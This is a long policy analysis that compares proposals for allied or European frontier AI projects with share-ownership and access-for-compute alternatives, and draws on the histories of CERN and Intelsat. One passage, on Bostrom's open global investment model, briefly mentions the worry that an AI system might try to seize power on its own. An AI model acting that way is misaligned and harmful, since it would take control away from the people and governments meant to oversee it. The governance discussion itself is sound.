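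The think tank's central estimate of the three-year budget is €31.5 billion. About €24.5 billion of this pays for chips, networking and buildings, €4.5 billion pays 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year, and the rest covers energy and operations. The laboratory would use 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", which the think tank expected to make it competitive in 2026. The European Union, national governments and private partners would provide most of the money at the start, and the laboratory could later earn more by licensing models and renting out spare computing power. AI chips last about four years, so the governments would soon need to pay for replacements.

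Petropoulos and colleagues propose dividing the research into two tracks. On the first, programme directors would give grants to universities and companies across Europe, as directors do at DARPA, the American defence research agency. The directors would have five to seven years and a lot of freedom, on the understanding that most programmes might fail. On the second, permanent in-house teams would work on anything sensitive or hard to divide, including large foundation models. At least a quarter of computing power and of staff spending would go to basic research on reliability and transparency, because managers might otherwise drift towards quick commercial results.

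Security would also have two tiers. Most research would be open and get only basic protection, at the first or second of RAND's five levels. Dangerous models and sensitive information would get the third or fourth. The fourth level is meant to stop most standard hacking operations by the most capable states, but not their top-priority attacks. According to the 2024 report, the laboratory might need the fifth level later.

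The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to vetted companies, which would help pay for the research and sell products based on the models. It would serve customers directly only if licensing was also too risky.

A company like Mistral could therefore use the laboratory's models, apply for its research money or keep competing with it, and nobody would ask it to close or merge. The 2024 report mentions Mistral mainly as evidence of Europe's weakness, noting that its best model ranked eleventh on a popular leaderboard, most of its funding came from American investors, and it had signed a controversial deal with Microsoft.

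Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking as the legal form, a type of public–private partnership that EU law already provides for. It could accept private money, sell products, admit countries outside the EU and set its own salaries. National representatives would sit on the board and decide strategy but not daily business. Their votes would be weighted partly by what each country had invested. Companies could advise but not vote. The founders would include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as well as EU countries. Countries that joined later as partial members would see only the less sensitive work.

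EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking through which European states share supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it, but it has been much slower to hire. The EU's auditors found that it could recruit only 21 more people in 2023, which brought its staff to 36. Petropoulos and colleagues blame the slow hiring partly on restrictive employment rules that EuroHPC chose for itself. They think a new body could avoid such rules, and it would need to, because their plan calls for about 100 times as many staff.

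### A shared base model for middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* aims more directly at producing competitive frontier models. Its main argument is that countries can share the fixed cost of training. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use, but the cost of training it is the same however many countries use it. If a training programme costs €10 billion, a country acting alone pays all of it, while ten equal partners pay €1 billion each for the same model.

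The partners would pool computing power, talent and data. They would start with public machines such as JUPITER, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, and add the EU's planned AI gigafactories. Most training data is already on the public internet, but developers have to clean it and pay experts to write and label examples. The partners could share these costs, and companies in member states might contribute their own data.

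The *Blueprint* counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This overstates the pool of available talent. A French researcher who has spent twenty years in California counts toward the 87, and the figure doesn't show how many would move. Citation counts also reflect influential older papers more than recent experience of training very large models, which few people outside the leading companies have.

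The partnership would handle pre-training, the stage that produces the base model, for all its members. Their companies could then concentrate on later training, specialised products and applications. The *Blueprint* compares this to public utilities and transport networks, which spare private firms the expense of building their own.

The partners would choose a few technical bets rather than match American spending. They would fund many small, exploratory projects and a few large training runs, and would look for better algorithms in areas such as reasoning, where more computing power may not be enough. They would also specialise in reliability, because companies in high-value industries want to control their AI tools and know that they work before using them widely. According to the proposal, middle powers could earn these companies' trust through strong data protection and dependable courts.

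Reliable AI is still scarce, as Hong's test suggests, but it is less clear that middle powers have an advantage in supplying it. Data protection law limits what a developer can do with a hospital's records, but it doesn't make a diagnosis more accurate. The leading companies also have strong reasons to make their models more reliable, and far more customers to report errors.

### Two proposals that say less about the model

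In an article for the news service Science|Business, Hoos and Irgens list six institutional features of CERN that they want their single research centre to copy. An international treaty would found the centre and guarantee its funding for decades. All the money would be public, and no company or individual government would control the centre, nor would the European Commission. Each country would send one scientist and one political delegate to the governing body. The centre would have one main site, where researchers would work temporarily before returning to their universities and companies. A coalition of willing EU states and like-minded countries could begin without the rest.

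This is quite different from the Brussels design, although both use CERN's name. Petropoulos and colleagues want private investors and an EU legal form, and they reject a treaty organisation because it would take too long to create. Hoos and Irgens think CERN owes much of its success to its independence from industry and from the Commission.

Irgens and Hoos don't commit the centre to training a base model. But in Science|Business' *Call for the EU to build publicly funded cutting-edge artificial intelligence*, Hoos argued for a public effort to build a European model instead of waiting for private European companies to do it, saying "I think we want our own." He also co-wrote the *Blueprint*, so it is reasonable to expect that his centre would train one. Companies would lend the centre staff and use its results, which Irgens and Hoos wanted to make widely available to industry and society.

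The Canadian proposal, *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation. It discusses a laboratory that countries might set up if they became worried enough about very advanced AI to cooperate closely, and compares it with an "AGI Manhattan Project" run by one country. The paper looks to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses under the strictest containment, for the laboratory's rules and decision-making. It also considers how the laboratory would protect its research secrets and what it would do if it discovered a threat to global security.

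The biological comparison suggests that safe containment is a higher priority for this laboratory than keeping up with the market. It doesn't settle the number of developers, because the world's dozens of Biosafety Level 4 laboratories follow a common containment standard without having a common owner. The joint laboratory would add a developer only if it trained its own models.

Such a project could even be exclusive. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, an earlier paper from the same think tank by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, considers allowing very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory. If states adopted that rule and set the risk threshold low enough, companies would have to stop their frontier work, much as they would under MAGIC.

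The table applies the four proposals to the hypothetical world of seven frontier developers.

| | Trains its own base model? | Main aim | Role of national developers | Developers, from 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Partly, depending on how good open-weight models are | Safer methods first, the frontier later | License its models, take its grants or compete | 8 if it reaches the frontier, 7 if not |
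| *Blueprint* | Yes, one shared by all members | The frontier, through selective bets | Build on the shared model or compete | 8 if it reaches the frontier, 7 if not |
| Hoos and Irgens | Probably | Large-scale public research | Lend staff and use the results | 8 if it reaches the frontier, 7 if not |
| Canadian joint laboratory | Depends on its mandate | Safe work on very advanced AI | Carry on, unless states reserve high-risk work for the laboratory | 7 or 8, fewer if it is exclusive |

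### How an additional developer could absorb smaller ones

The first three plans would leave companies legally free to continue. But a large new laboratory would compete with Europe's smaller developers for people, public money and machines, and some of those developers might not survive.

The most obvious risk is that a new developer would take staff from existing European ones. The Centre for Future Generations thinks AI specialists are so scarce that Europe must gather them in one place. Some of the 3,000 staff would come from American companies, which could replace them, but many would come from European universities or companies like Mistral. A small developer that lost its twenty best engineers might have to give up training base models. The risk is lower in Hoos and Irgens's plan because their researchers would return home after two years, though that is a long absence in this field.

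Public money would probably move too. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest redirecting part of the existing EU budget. The 2024 report dismisses small public efforts such as ALT-EDIC, in which 16 EU countries planned to train models in their own languages, as unrealistic ways to build competitive models with less than €100 million between so many participants. Programmes like that would be easy to cut. The Swiss government might also be reluctant to fund both the joint project and the consortium behind its national model, since Switzerland is on the list of founders.

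Computing power is more of a problem for the *Blueprint*, which relies on public machines that already have users. The EU's AI Factories, for example, give start-ups and academics time on supercomputers. A frontier training run could occupy a machine for months, so the partners would have to build new capacity or turn those users away.

The shared base model might end other developers' lines of base models even if the partnership took nothing from them. If Mistral accepted the *Blueprint*'s offer and stopped pre-training, it would keep its staff, customers and name, and might well become more profitable, but it would no longer have base models of its own. If it refused, it would have to compete with a subsidised model that its customers could use cheaply.

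The number of frontier developers doesn't reflect these losses. Suppose the world has seven frontier developers and three smaller European ones, and each trains its own base models, so there are ten lineages. A joint project then reaches the frontier, and all three smaller developers either lose their staff to it or switch to its model. There are now eight frontier developers, but the number of lineages has fallen from ten to eight. If the project had fallen short of the frontier, there would still be seven frontier developers, and Europe would have one lineage instead of three.

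The exchange may be worth making if the project succeeds. A model that is far behind is a poor replacement for a leading model found to have a serious flaw, so one independent model at the frontier is probably worth more than three well below it. If the project fails, Europe loses developers that might have improved or found a cheaper method. Petropoulos and colleagues offer a partial safeguard by proposing that the laboratory take on only work that universities and companies are unlikely to do. That rule would protect Mistral if the board enforced it, but it is hard to reconcile with building general-purpose foundation models, which is Mistral's business.

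### Do allies need a frontier model of their own?

The *Blueprint* argues that middle powers need a frontier model of their own to avoid both dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier's government or companies could copy their data, raise prices, hold back the best versions or cut them off. If they avoid foreign models, their economies and armed forces could fall behind those of countries that use them.

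The Centre for Future Generations makes a similar case for Europe. Its 2024 report notes that Apple and Meta had already kept some AI products out of the EU. The companies chose to do this, so their decisions are evidence that Europe can lose access, but not that a foreign government would threaten to cut it off. The Centre also doubts that regulation is enough, because a developer outside Europe can ignore the European market and criminals can still use its model against European targets.

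The *Blueprint* argues against relying on open-weight models, the obvious alternative to building a new developer, for three reasons. Licences may forbid military or commercial uses. Governments may stop companies from publishing the most capable models once these could help someone build a weapon. And a country that always uses slightly worse AI is worse off throughout its economy, while the leaders earn the profits that fund the next model.

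The reply about future restrictions is the most persuasive. Nobody can switch off weights that a government has already downloaded, so open models protect it fairly well against a sudden cut-off, but they don't protect it from falling behind if new releases stop. The current gap between open models and the leading ones is a weaker argument. The *Blueprint* puts open models more than six months behind when it compares the options, but elsewhere it says some of them nearly match the leaders in certain abilities, with a lag of three months. A model three months behind would be adequate for many public services.

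A frontier model would not make the partners independent either, because they would train it on chips from American companies. The *Blueprint* acknowledges this in its notes and says that ending this dependence would require a parallel investment in chips. Depending on American chips would still be somewhat safer than depending on American closed models. If Washington blocked chip exports, the partners could keep using the chips they had for several years, but they would lose a closed model as soon as their access was cut off.

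The authors call a multinational partnership the only viable way to be competitive and sovereign at a manageable cost. They compare it with only three alternatives: importing closed models, adopting open ones and backing national companies. They don't consider whether allies could bargain for guaranteed access or buy a stake in an existing developer. They also assume that the partnership would reach the frontier, which is the main thing in doubt.

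### Would it arrive too late?

CERN's history suggests that an AI centre founded by treaty would take years to set up. In a short history of CERN's founding, Konrad Seifert counts almost four and a half years from the speech that proposed a shared laboratory, in December 1949, to the last ratification. At that pace, the treaty for an AI centre proposed in December 2026 would be complete in the middle of 2031. At EuroHPC's pace, a Joint Undertaking could open in October 2027, but it would then have to hire people, build data centres and train a model.

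The plans are already dated. The 200,000 chips in the 2024 report were meant to be competitive in 2026, and the think tank warned at the time that the following months could decide whether the project succeeded.

Petropoulos and colleagues answered this objection just after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to put $100 billion into American data centres. They called giving up "the wrong takeaway". DeepSeek had just built an impressive model with relatively few resources, and companies were getting more of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. A newcomer might therefore do well without the largest budget. The *Blueprint* also cites DeepSeek, along with Mistral, as proof that clever design can partly make up for lower spending.

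Chinese developers have since stayed within a few months of the leaders, which supports the claim about money. Their success is weaker evidence about starting late, because DeepSeek and Moonshot already had teams that had trained several models together, and a new international body would have no such team. The *Blueprint* also warns that followers will fall further behind once AI systems can do much of the work of AI research. It uses this to argue against copying the leaders, but a new partnership would also begin as a follower.

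Both groups have a fallback. The *Blueprint* says that even a partnership that missed the frontier would leave its members with returning researchers, good datasets and useful infrastructure. The Centre for Future Generations points out that Europe could rent the chips to companies and academics. Renting them out would limit the financial loss but turn the project into a shared computing centre. The *Blueprint* concedes that only frontier-competitive models would free the partnership's members from the choice between dependency and weakness, so the fallback would not achieve what the founders joined for.

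### Would governments spread the money too thinly?

European governments like some of their money to be spent at home. But spreading a frontier model's training across distant sites slows it down, because the chips constantly exchange results. The 2024 report therefore limits the project to five campuses. Each would have 40,000 superchips, enough by the report's calculations to train a model of the size that leading companies were then preparing. A project that put a small computer in every country would probably produce models that few people wanted to use.

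Petropoulos and colleagues propose a sensible compromise. Countries without a campus could still receive research grants, since a university in Lisbon or Warsaw can study interpretability without owning a huge data centre. The board would have little influence over individual programmes, because its members might otherwise favour their own industries. But countries that contribute more money would have more votes on strategy, which includes some of the decisions they would most like to influence, such as where to put a €5 billion campus.

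The *Blueprint* is more open to spreading facilities across countries. It proposes a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, and lets members contribute machines or staff instead of money. It cites a Franco-British project on federated learning, a method in which each site trains on its own data and shares only what the model has learned. This lets countries cooperate without handing over sensitive data. Distance between sites still has drawbacks, and the *Blueprint* acknowledges that concentrated computing power will keep some advantage.

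Scientists disagree about this as well. When the Commission's scientific advisers recommended their distributed institute, critics in *EU science advisers back call for a 'CERN for AI'* (2024) called the plan too narrow, too spread out and vague about its budget. Hoos argued that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point". The advisers' side replied in Science|Business' *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* that they had found no consensus among scientists. The two sides wanted different things, however. Spreading the work across twenty places can suit an institute that helps biologists and chemists use AI, but not a team training one large model.

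### Would it add another racer?

If a joint project reached the frontier without replacing anyone, the leading companies would have one more competitor close behind them. The proposals' main answer is that this competitor would behave differently. The *Blueprint* notes that a partnership of governments would not have to satisfy shareholders every quarter. It also expresses the hope that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers and so push companies to become more responsible. The Centre for Future Generations expects high standards of transparency to put similar pressure on companies through their customers.

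Petropoulos and colleagues also propose a safety framework for the laboratory, under which more dangerous abilities would trigger stricter security and limits on release. A separate plan would specify in advance when the laboratory needed new checks on its management. Independent experts would audit its safety and strategy, and the board of national representatives would have to approve major decisions to scale up or release a model.

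These restraints are better than a general promise to be responsible, but governments would be asked to fund the laboratory largely because Europe is falling behind. The report that proposes the audits also warns that Europe cannot spend years on policy research while the United States and China pull further ahead. If the laboratory's best model failed a safety test a month before a competitor's release, a delay would need approval from a board representing the governments that had paid €30 billion to catch up. The plan reserves a quarter of its resources for basic research, but it has no rule that would require the board to approve the delay.

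## Alternatives that create no new developer: shares in existing labs and access agreements

Allied governments can benefit from frontier models without building one. They can buy shares in the companies that build them, or offer those companies something they need, such as electricity or factory data, in return for assured use of their models. These arrangements change who owns the models, who uses them and who can cut off access. In most versions the number of frontier developers stays the same, so these arrangements are the baseline for judging a joint project.

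### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out the first option in detail. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, calls his model "basically the status quo", with improvements. It has five elements:

1. One or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors all over the world, including foreign governments.
2. The host country, probably the United States, makes it as hard as possible for any government to seize the companies.
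3. The companies govern themselves more strictly than ordinary large firms. Their boards might meet more often, for example, and have their own resources for internal oversight.
4. The host government sets rules for responsible development, or forms a partnership with the companies.
5. States add international agreements where they want them and can reach them.

Shares would come in several classes. In Bostrom's example, anyone could buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could hold Class B shares, which carry 10 votes each, or Class C shares, which carry 1,000. One country's investors might own up to 20% of the company.

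An ally's influence would depend heavily on the class of its shares. If founders held 1% of the shares as Class C and everyone else held Class A, the founders would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. An ally with a 20% stake would have less than 2% of the votes. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would like both votes and profits to be widely spread. Still, an ally that wanted influence would have to negotiate for votes as well as a share of the profits.

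To protect investors, the host government would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also place data centres in several countries, so that those countries could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its word. This threat is weakened by the fact that a government that seized a data centre would not necessarily get a working copy of the model.

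American law already gives the US government ways around such promises. Bostrom describes how the government controls defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin without owning them. It can make them put government orders first, and a review committee can block foreign investors, cap their stakes or restrict their votes. If the government came to regard AGI as a military technology, it could use the same powers to undo much of the first element. Bostrom replies that wide ownership would give powerful people, in America and abroad, a personal reason to defend the company's property rights. That may well deter a hostile takeover by the state, but American shareholders would lose little from a rule that only took away foreigners' votes.

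The number of developers depends on which version governments choose. If several companies stay in business, the number doesn't change. But Bostrom also describes a version with one favoured company, which could buy its competitors while the government waived competition law and restricted other firms' access to chips. In the hypothetical world of seven developers, a company that bought the other four in the allied states would leave three, as would a successful exclusive project. Bostrom takes no position on which version is better.

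### Shares compared with a government project

Bostrom's main comparison is with a "Manhattan Project for AI", a national project run by the US government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. He measures inequality of ownership with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of people share something equally and everyone else has nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a national project would have a coefficient of about 0.96 even if it treated all Americans equally. Bostrom estimates that world share ownership is slightly less unequal, with a coefficient between 0.90 and 0.92.

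A joint project does better on this measure than a national one. The nine countries that Forethought proposes as founders have roughly 9% of the world's population, so a project shared equally among their citizens would score about 0.91. The calculation is therefore an argument against nationalisation, but gives little reason to prefer shares to an allied project.

Bostrom's case against projects modelled on CERN or Intelsat is mostly practical. Their founders would need years to negotiate treaties, while investors can buy shares now. Courts and companies have long experience with property rights and almost none with jointly governed AGI. Current leaders and funders might refuse to hand power to a new body, and a project that recruited from nearly 200 countries would struggle to keep secrets. No international organisation runs a frontier developer today. A project with nine members would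 have less trouble keeping secrets than one run by the United Nations, but either would take years to negotiate.

Bostrom also expects foreign shareholders to have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it, because they would profit from its success. He concedes that shares alone would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, and that a joint project might offer them stronger assurances.

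Readers of the paper objected that the model seems to let companies do as they like, with no protection against a company that used its AGI to seize power or an AI system that tried to do so on its own. Bostrom replied that governments would still act, but by regulating companies or partnering with them instead of running a project. Both the company and the host government could block the release of a dangerous system, whereas a national project has only one veto. He considered takeover by an AI system a problem for every model of governance. Another researcher disagreed, pointing out that an international halt to development would prevent it directly.

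The reply is right that the model allows strict regulation, since the host government could even shut down development until a company met safety standards. But most of the safety would have to come from those rules, and the paper doesn't cover what they should be. The company's veto also achieves little when there are several companies because, as Bostrom acknowledges, if one declines to build a harmful product, another may build it. The host government would then hold the veto that matters, and allied shareholders would have no part in it.

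### Trading resources for access

Shares would give an ally some of the profits without guaranteeing it access to the models. Bostrom accepts that the United States might restrict sales of the most capable systems to other countries, including those whose citizens had invested. An ally that mainly wants to use frontier AI needs an access agreement instead.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, proposed an access agreement he calls "compute-for-access" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. AI companies are short of the computing power they need to run their models for customers. An ally would host data centres that relieve the shortage, and in return the companies would guarantee it access at least as good as American commercial customers get. Leicht argues in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* that this is urgent because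 most countries without their own frontier models will by default bear the risks of AI and get few of its benefits.

The American government has offered similar trades. *Forging a Pax Silica* (Leicht, 2025) describes an American initiative, announced in December 2025, under which allies would get American software and AI infrastructure in exchange for access to their chipmaking, critical minerals and advanced manufacturing. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (GPPi, 2026) covers a second programme, which promotes exports of everything from AI infrastructure to applications so that other countries don't turn to China. Because the American government wants allies as customers, they have something to bargain with besides land and electricity.

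Two later proposals apply the idea to Europe, and the competition economist Cristina Caffarra has criticised both. *Europe 2031* is a scenario in which Europe loses access to frontier models and becomes an economic wasteland within five years. *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) summarises the scenario's remedy as permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks for American cloud companies that build in Europe, in exchange for guaranteed access.

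By Caffarra's account, Leicht's essay "Alliance Engine" concedes that hosting foreign data centres is "not a geopolitical strategy". It proposes that European manufacturers also form joint ventures with American AI companies, combining industrial data and expertise with frontier models. Governments would subsidise the ventures and relax their rules on industrial data. Each side would depend on the other, so neither could easily take all the gains. Leicht hopes that allies with manufacturing capacity would share in the growth and gain leverage over the American AI industry.

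These two kinds of trade create different dependencies. A company that has built a data centre in Norway can't move it, so the Norwegian government keeps some leverage after construction, at least until the chips need replacing. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure, which should make sites that are ready soon especially valuable. In an industrial partnership, by contrast, the manufacturer finds it hard to leave because it has rebuilt its production around someone else's model.

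In both cases the supplier can still withdraw the model. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* points out that an American supplier can control who uses a system, for what purposes and with which updates, long after delivery. This control is strongest when the company hosts the model itself. A promise of equal treatment with American customers would have been little help in June 2026, when two leading American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The government lifted its export controls on the models, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported.

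Both the company and the US government would therefore need to sign an access agreement. Even then, if a later administration ignored the agreement, an ally would have to rely on the threat of retaliation, for instance by cutting off electricity to a data centre.

### Would allies get a fair share?

Caffarra's deeper objection is economic. She returned to it in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), which disputes the assumption that each side would contribute what it is good at and share the gains under a lasting contract. She argues that the gains go to whoever has more bargaining power, which depends on what each side could do without the other. Once a factory runs on one company's model and computing power, it has no good alternative, so its owner has to accept worse terms.

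Suppose a manufacturer and an AI company together create €100 million of extra value a year, and the AI company gets none of it without a deal. If the manufacturer could gain €80 million by switching to another model, it will insist on at least that much. An even split of the remaining €20 million gives it €90 million in total. Several years later, switching has become so disruptive that the manufacturer would gain only €30 million from it. An even split of the other €70 million now gives it €65 million, although the partnership still creates €100 million a year.

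The AI company would also learn a lot about the manufacturer. Caffarra notes that a model would have to take in the firm's processes, trade secrets, customer contracts and profit margins to be useful throughout the business. She doubts that this information would stay in Europe, whatever the contract said. As a precedent, she cites the previous generation of American platforms. European firms built businesses on search engines and app stores, expecting fair terms because an app store needs apps. But with two app stores and about two million apps, no single developer had much leverage.

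The precedent fits small firms better than large ones, because a manufacturer of industrial machinery with decades of unusual data is harder to replace than one app among two million and could demand more. Caffarra also overstates her case when she claims that long-term contracts are almost never enforceable, since companies do enforce them in court. But courts can't restore the alternatives a manufacturer gave up when it signed, and they may not help if the supplier stopped service because its own government ordered it to.

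Caffarra would prefer Europe to build its own "stack", the chain of computing power, models and software that its applications depend on. This need not add a frontier developer. She points to open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, which many Europeans use. A manufacturer could run one on European machines. Even a somewhat worse open model could limit what an American supplier charged, provided the manufacturer could switch to it. To keep switching possible, governments that subsidise industrial partnerships could require manufacturers to keep their data in a form that other models can use and to test a replacement regularly. That would add to the cost, but it would protect manufacturers better than a promise to share the gains fairly.

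### Bargaining as a group

Allies could also improve their terms by negotiating together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) argues that middle powers acting together can preserve "meaningful technological agency", including a choice between the United States and China.

Countries have more leverage over a company when they negotiate as a group, because the company has fewer alternatives. If ten countries compete to host three data centres, the company can play them off against one another until the winners ask for very little. Agreeing on minimum terms would limit this, but the agreement would be hard to maintain, because each country could gain by quietly accepting a slightly worse deal in exchange for being chosen first. A customs union like the EU has some experience with this problem, but a looser group that included Canada and South Korea would find it harder to manage.

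Allied states could also persuade an existing developer to move. In March 2026, Leicht published a "realistic roadmap" for American allies on poaching a frontier lab in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. If a whole company moved, the number of developers would stay the same, but a different government would have authority over the company. The new host would still depend on American chips. If only some of the staff left and founded a second company, there could be one more developer, provided both companies reached the frontier.

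The table applies these options to the hypothetical world of seven frontier developers.

| Arrangement | Developers, from 7 | Who owns them | Who gets to use the models | Who can cut off the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in several companies | 7 | Investors worldwide | Customers the company and host government allow | The company or host government |
| Shares in one favoured company | 3 if it buys the other four allied companies | Investors worldwide | Customers the company and host government allow | The company or host government |
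| Data centres in return for access | 7 | Existing owners | The ally, on the same terms as American customers | The company or US government, at the risk of losing the data centres |
| Industrial partnerships | 7 | Existing owners | Manufacturers in the joint ventures | The company or US government, at the risk of losing industrial data |
| Moving a whole company to an ally | 7 | Existing owners, perhaps with new investors | Customers the company and new host allow | The company or new host, though the US could withhold chips |

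Access agreements don't change the number of developers, but their terms depend on how many there are. A buyer with five American suppliers can get a better price than a buyer with one, and can switch if a company withdraws its model for commercial reasons. But the US government can restrict exports from all five, so having several suppliers doesn't protect the buyer from an export ban. To be protected, the buyer needs a supplier outside American control, or weights it has already downloaded. A joint project that reached the frontier could therefore help even allies that never used its model, because American companies would know that those allies could switch to it.

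## What happened to national efforts in earlier joint projects

People who propose a joint AI project often cite CERN, Intelsat or Airbus as evidence that allied governments can build advanced technology together. When each began, some member countries, or companies in them, were already doing similar work, so their histories give some idea of whether a joint project replaces national efforts or operates beside them.

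### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954: Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. Hoos and Irgens write that they did so because physicists were leaving a ruined Europe for the United States and no European country could by itself match either superpower in nuclear physics. The founding convention limited CERN to pure research with no military purpose and required it to make its results public.

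CERN's members paid roughly in proportion to national income. Britain and France each owed 23.84% of the first budgets, and Greece owed less than 1%. But each state has one vote in CERN's council, and a simple majority is normally enough, as Chatham House explains. In an ordinary vote, seven founders that together paid less than a fifth of the budget could outvote the five that paid the rest.

CERN's convention didn't forbid national particle accelerators, and the larger members went on building them. CERN's first big machine, the Proton Synchrotron, started up in 1959 and reached 28 GeV (billion electronvolts, a measure of the particles' energy). France had opened its 3 GeV Saturne in 1958. Britain spent about £11 million on Nimrod, a 7 GeV proton machine that ran from 1964, and then added NINA, which accelerated electrons. West Germany opened a 6 GeV electron machine in 1964 at DESY, its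 new laboratory in Hamburg. The electron machines complemented CERN's by allowing experiments that its protons did not.

The British machines closed because of CERN's second big accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron. The British government refused to join the project in 1968 but changed its mind two years later. The Science Research Council, which paid for particle physics at home and at CERN, could not afford everything, so it gradually cut the home programme. NINA closed in 1977 and Nimrod in June 1978, soon after the new machine opened in Geneva.

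Money was one reason, and Nimrod's outdated design was another. It used an old method of focusing the beam, and the newer method could have reached much higher energies at the same cost, so Nimrod would probably not have lasted much longer anyway. Britain stopped building accelerators for particle physics, but the two laboratories survived by building them for other fields. One built a neutron source on Nimrod's site, and the other replaced NINA with a machine that produced X-rays for studying materials.

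West Germany also paid its share of the new CERN machine but kept expanding DESY. In 1979, physicists there found the first direct evidence of the gluon, the particle that holds quarks together. DESY ran its last large particle collider until 2007.

In Western Europe, no organisation had a particle-physics machine of 5 GeV or more in 1954. Three did in 1966 (CERN, Britain and West Germany), two in 1980 and only CERN after 2007. CERN at first built alongside national programmes and became the only builder half a century later, without any ban on national machines. Governments paid for both the national machines and CERN, so they could close the national ones to fund the joint one. They have no such control over a private AI company. The public consortium behind Switzerland's national AI model is in a position much more like that of Britain's Nimrod accelerator.

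### Intelsat's monopoly

Of the three projects, Intelsat came closest to being exclusive. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) traces it to 1961, when President Kennedy promised a global system of communications satellites. The United States wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which had announced plans for its own system in 1960.

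The first effort that Intelsat displaced was a private American one, AT&T's planned satellite system. The satellites would have moved across the sky at medium altitude, so each ground station would have needed expensive tracking equipment, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. In 1962 Congress instead created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of 15. Telephone and telegraph companies could buy half the shares, and the public the other half.

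The United States, several western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964. Members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the system, which gave the United States about 61%. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, and the Europeans had the rest. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, with the founders giving up theirs proportionally, so the American share could have fallen to about 50.6%. Forethought puts the starting American share at 60.1%, but that could have fallen to 49.9%, below the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought also reports.

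Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant at least some European support. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them alone. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

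The American negotiators also insisted that no member authorise a competing satellite system. Rein and Frank (1989), in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, conclude that the negotiators essentially got this promise from all the interim members. American regulators made sure that Intelsat had customers by requiring AT&T to activate a satellite circuit for every undersea cable circuit it wanted to use.

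However, Intelsat's monopoly covered owning and running the satellites, not building them. Comsat, which managed the system for the members, bought satellites from competing manufacturers, and European firms gradually won more of this work. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), companies outside the United States got none of the spending on the first generation of satellites, 3% on the second, 6% on the third and 28% to 37% on the fourth.

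A joint AGI project could copy this arrangement by paying several companies to train separate base models. The models would have one owner but several lineages, which would protect against shared flaws better than using a single contractor. This would cost much more, because the project would pay for several frontier training runs instead of one.

### Symphonie and the end of the monopoly

France and West Germany had each been planning a communications satellite when they merged their programmes in June 1967. Their joint satellite, Symphonie, replaced the two national efforts and threatened to become Intelsat's first Western competitor. CIA analysts thought the two governments wanted to catch up in aerospace technology, win more Intelsat contracts and avoid a minor role in global communications.

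The expected cost of the Symphonie satellite rose from $40 million in 1967 to almost $130 million in 1970, and its planned launch slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973. The partners had agreed to divide contracts equally between French and German industry, and had to reshuffle the work several times to keep the balance. They also designed the satellite for Europa II, a planned European rocket that could lift only about 400 pounds into the required orbit, so the engineers gave up one of the satellite's three transmitting antennas.

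The United States had the rockets that Europe lacked. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967) let American officials refuse satellites, parts, designs or launches to countries whose plans conflicted with Intelsat. The 1967 version left officials to judge each request, although Forethought describes the memorandum as a ban on launching competitors. When the White House was discussing how to use this power a year later, O'Malley and O'Connell (1968), in *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968*, advised against promising even Canada a launch for its domestic satellite without safeguards for Intelsat, because France would immediately ask for the same. O'Connell, the president's telecommunications adviser, called launches "the one area" where the United States could protect its commitments to Intelsat.

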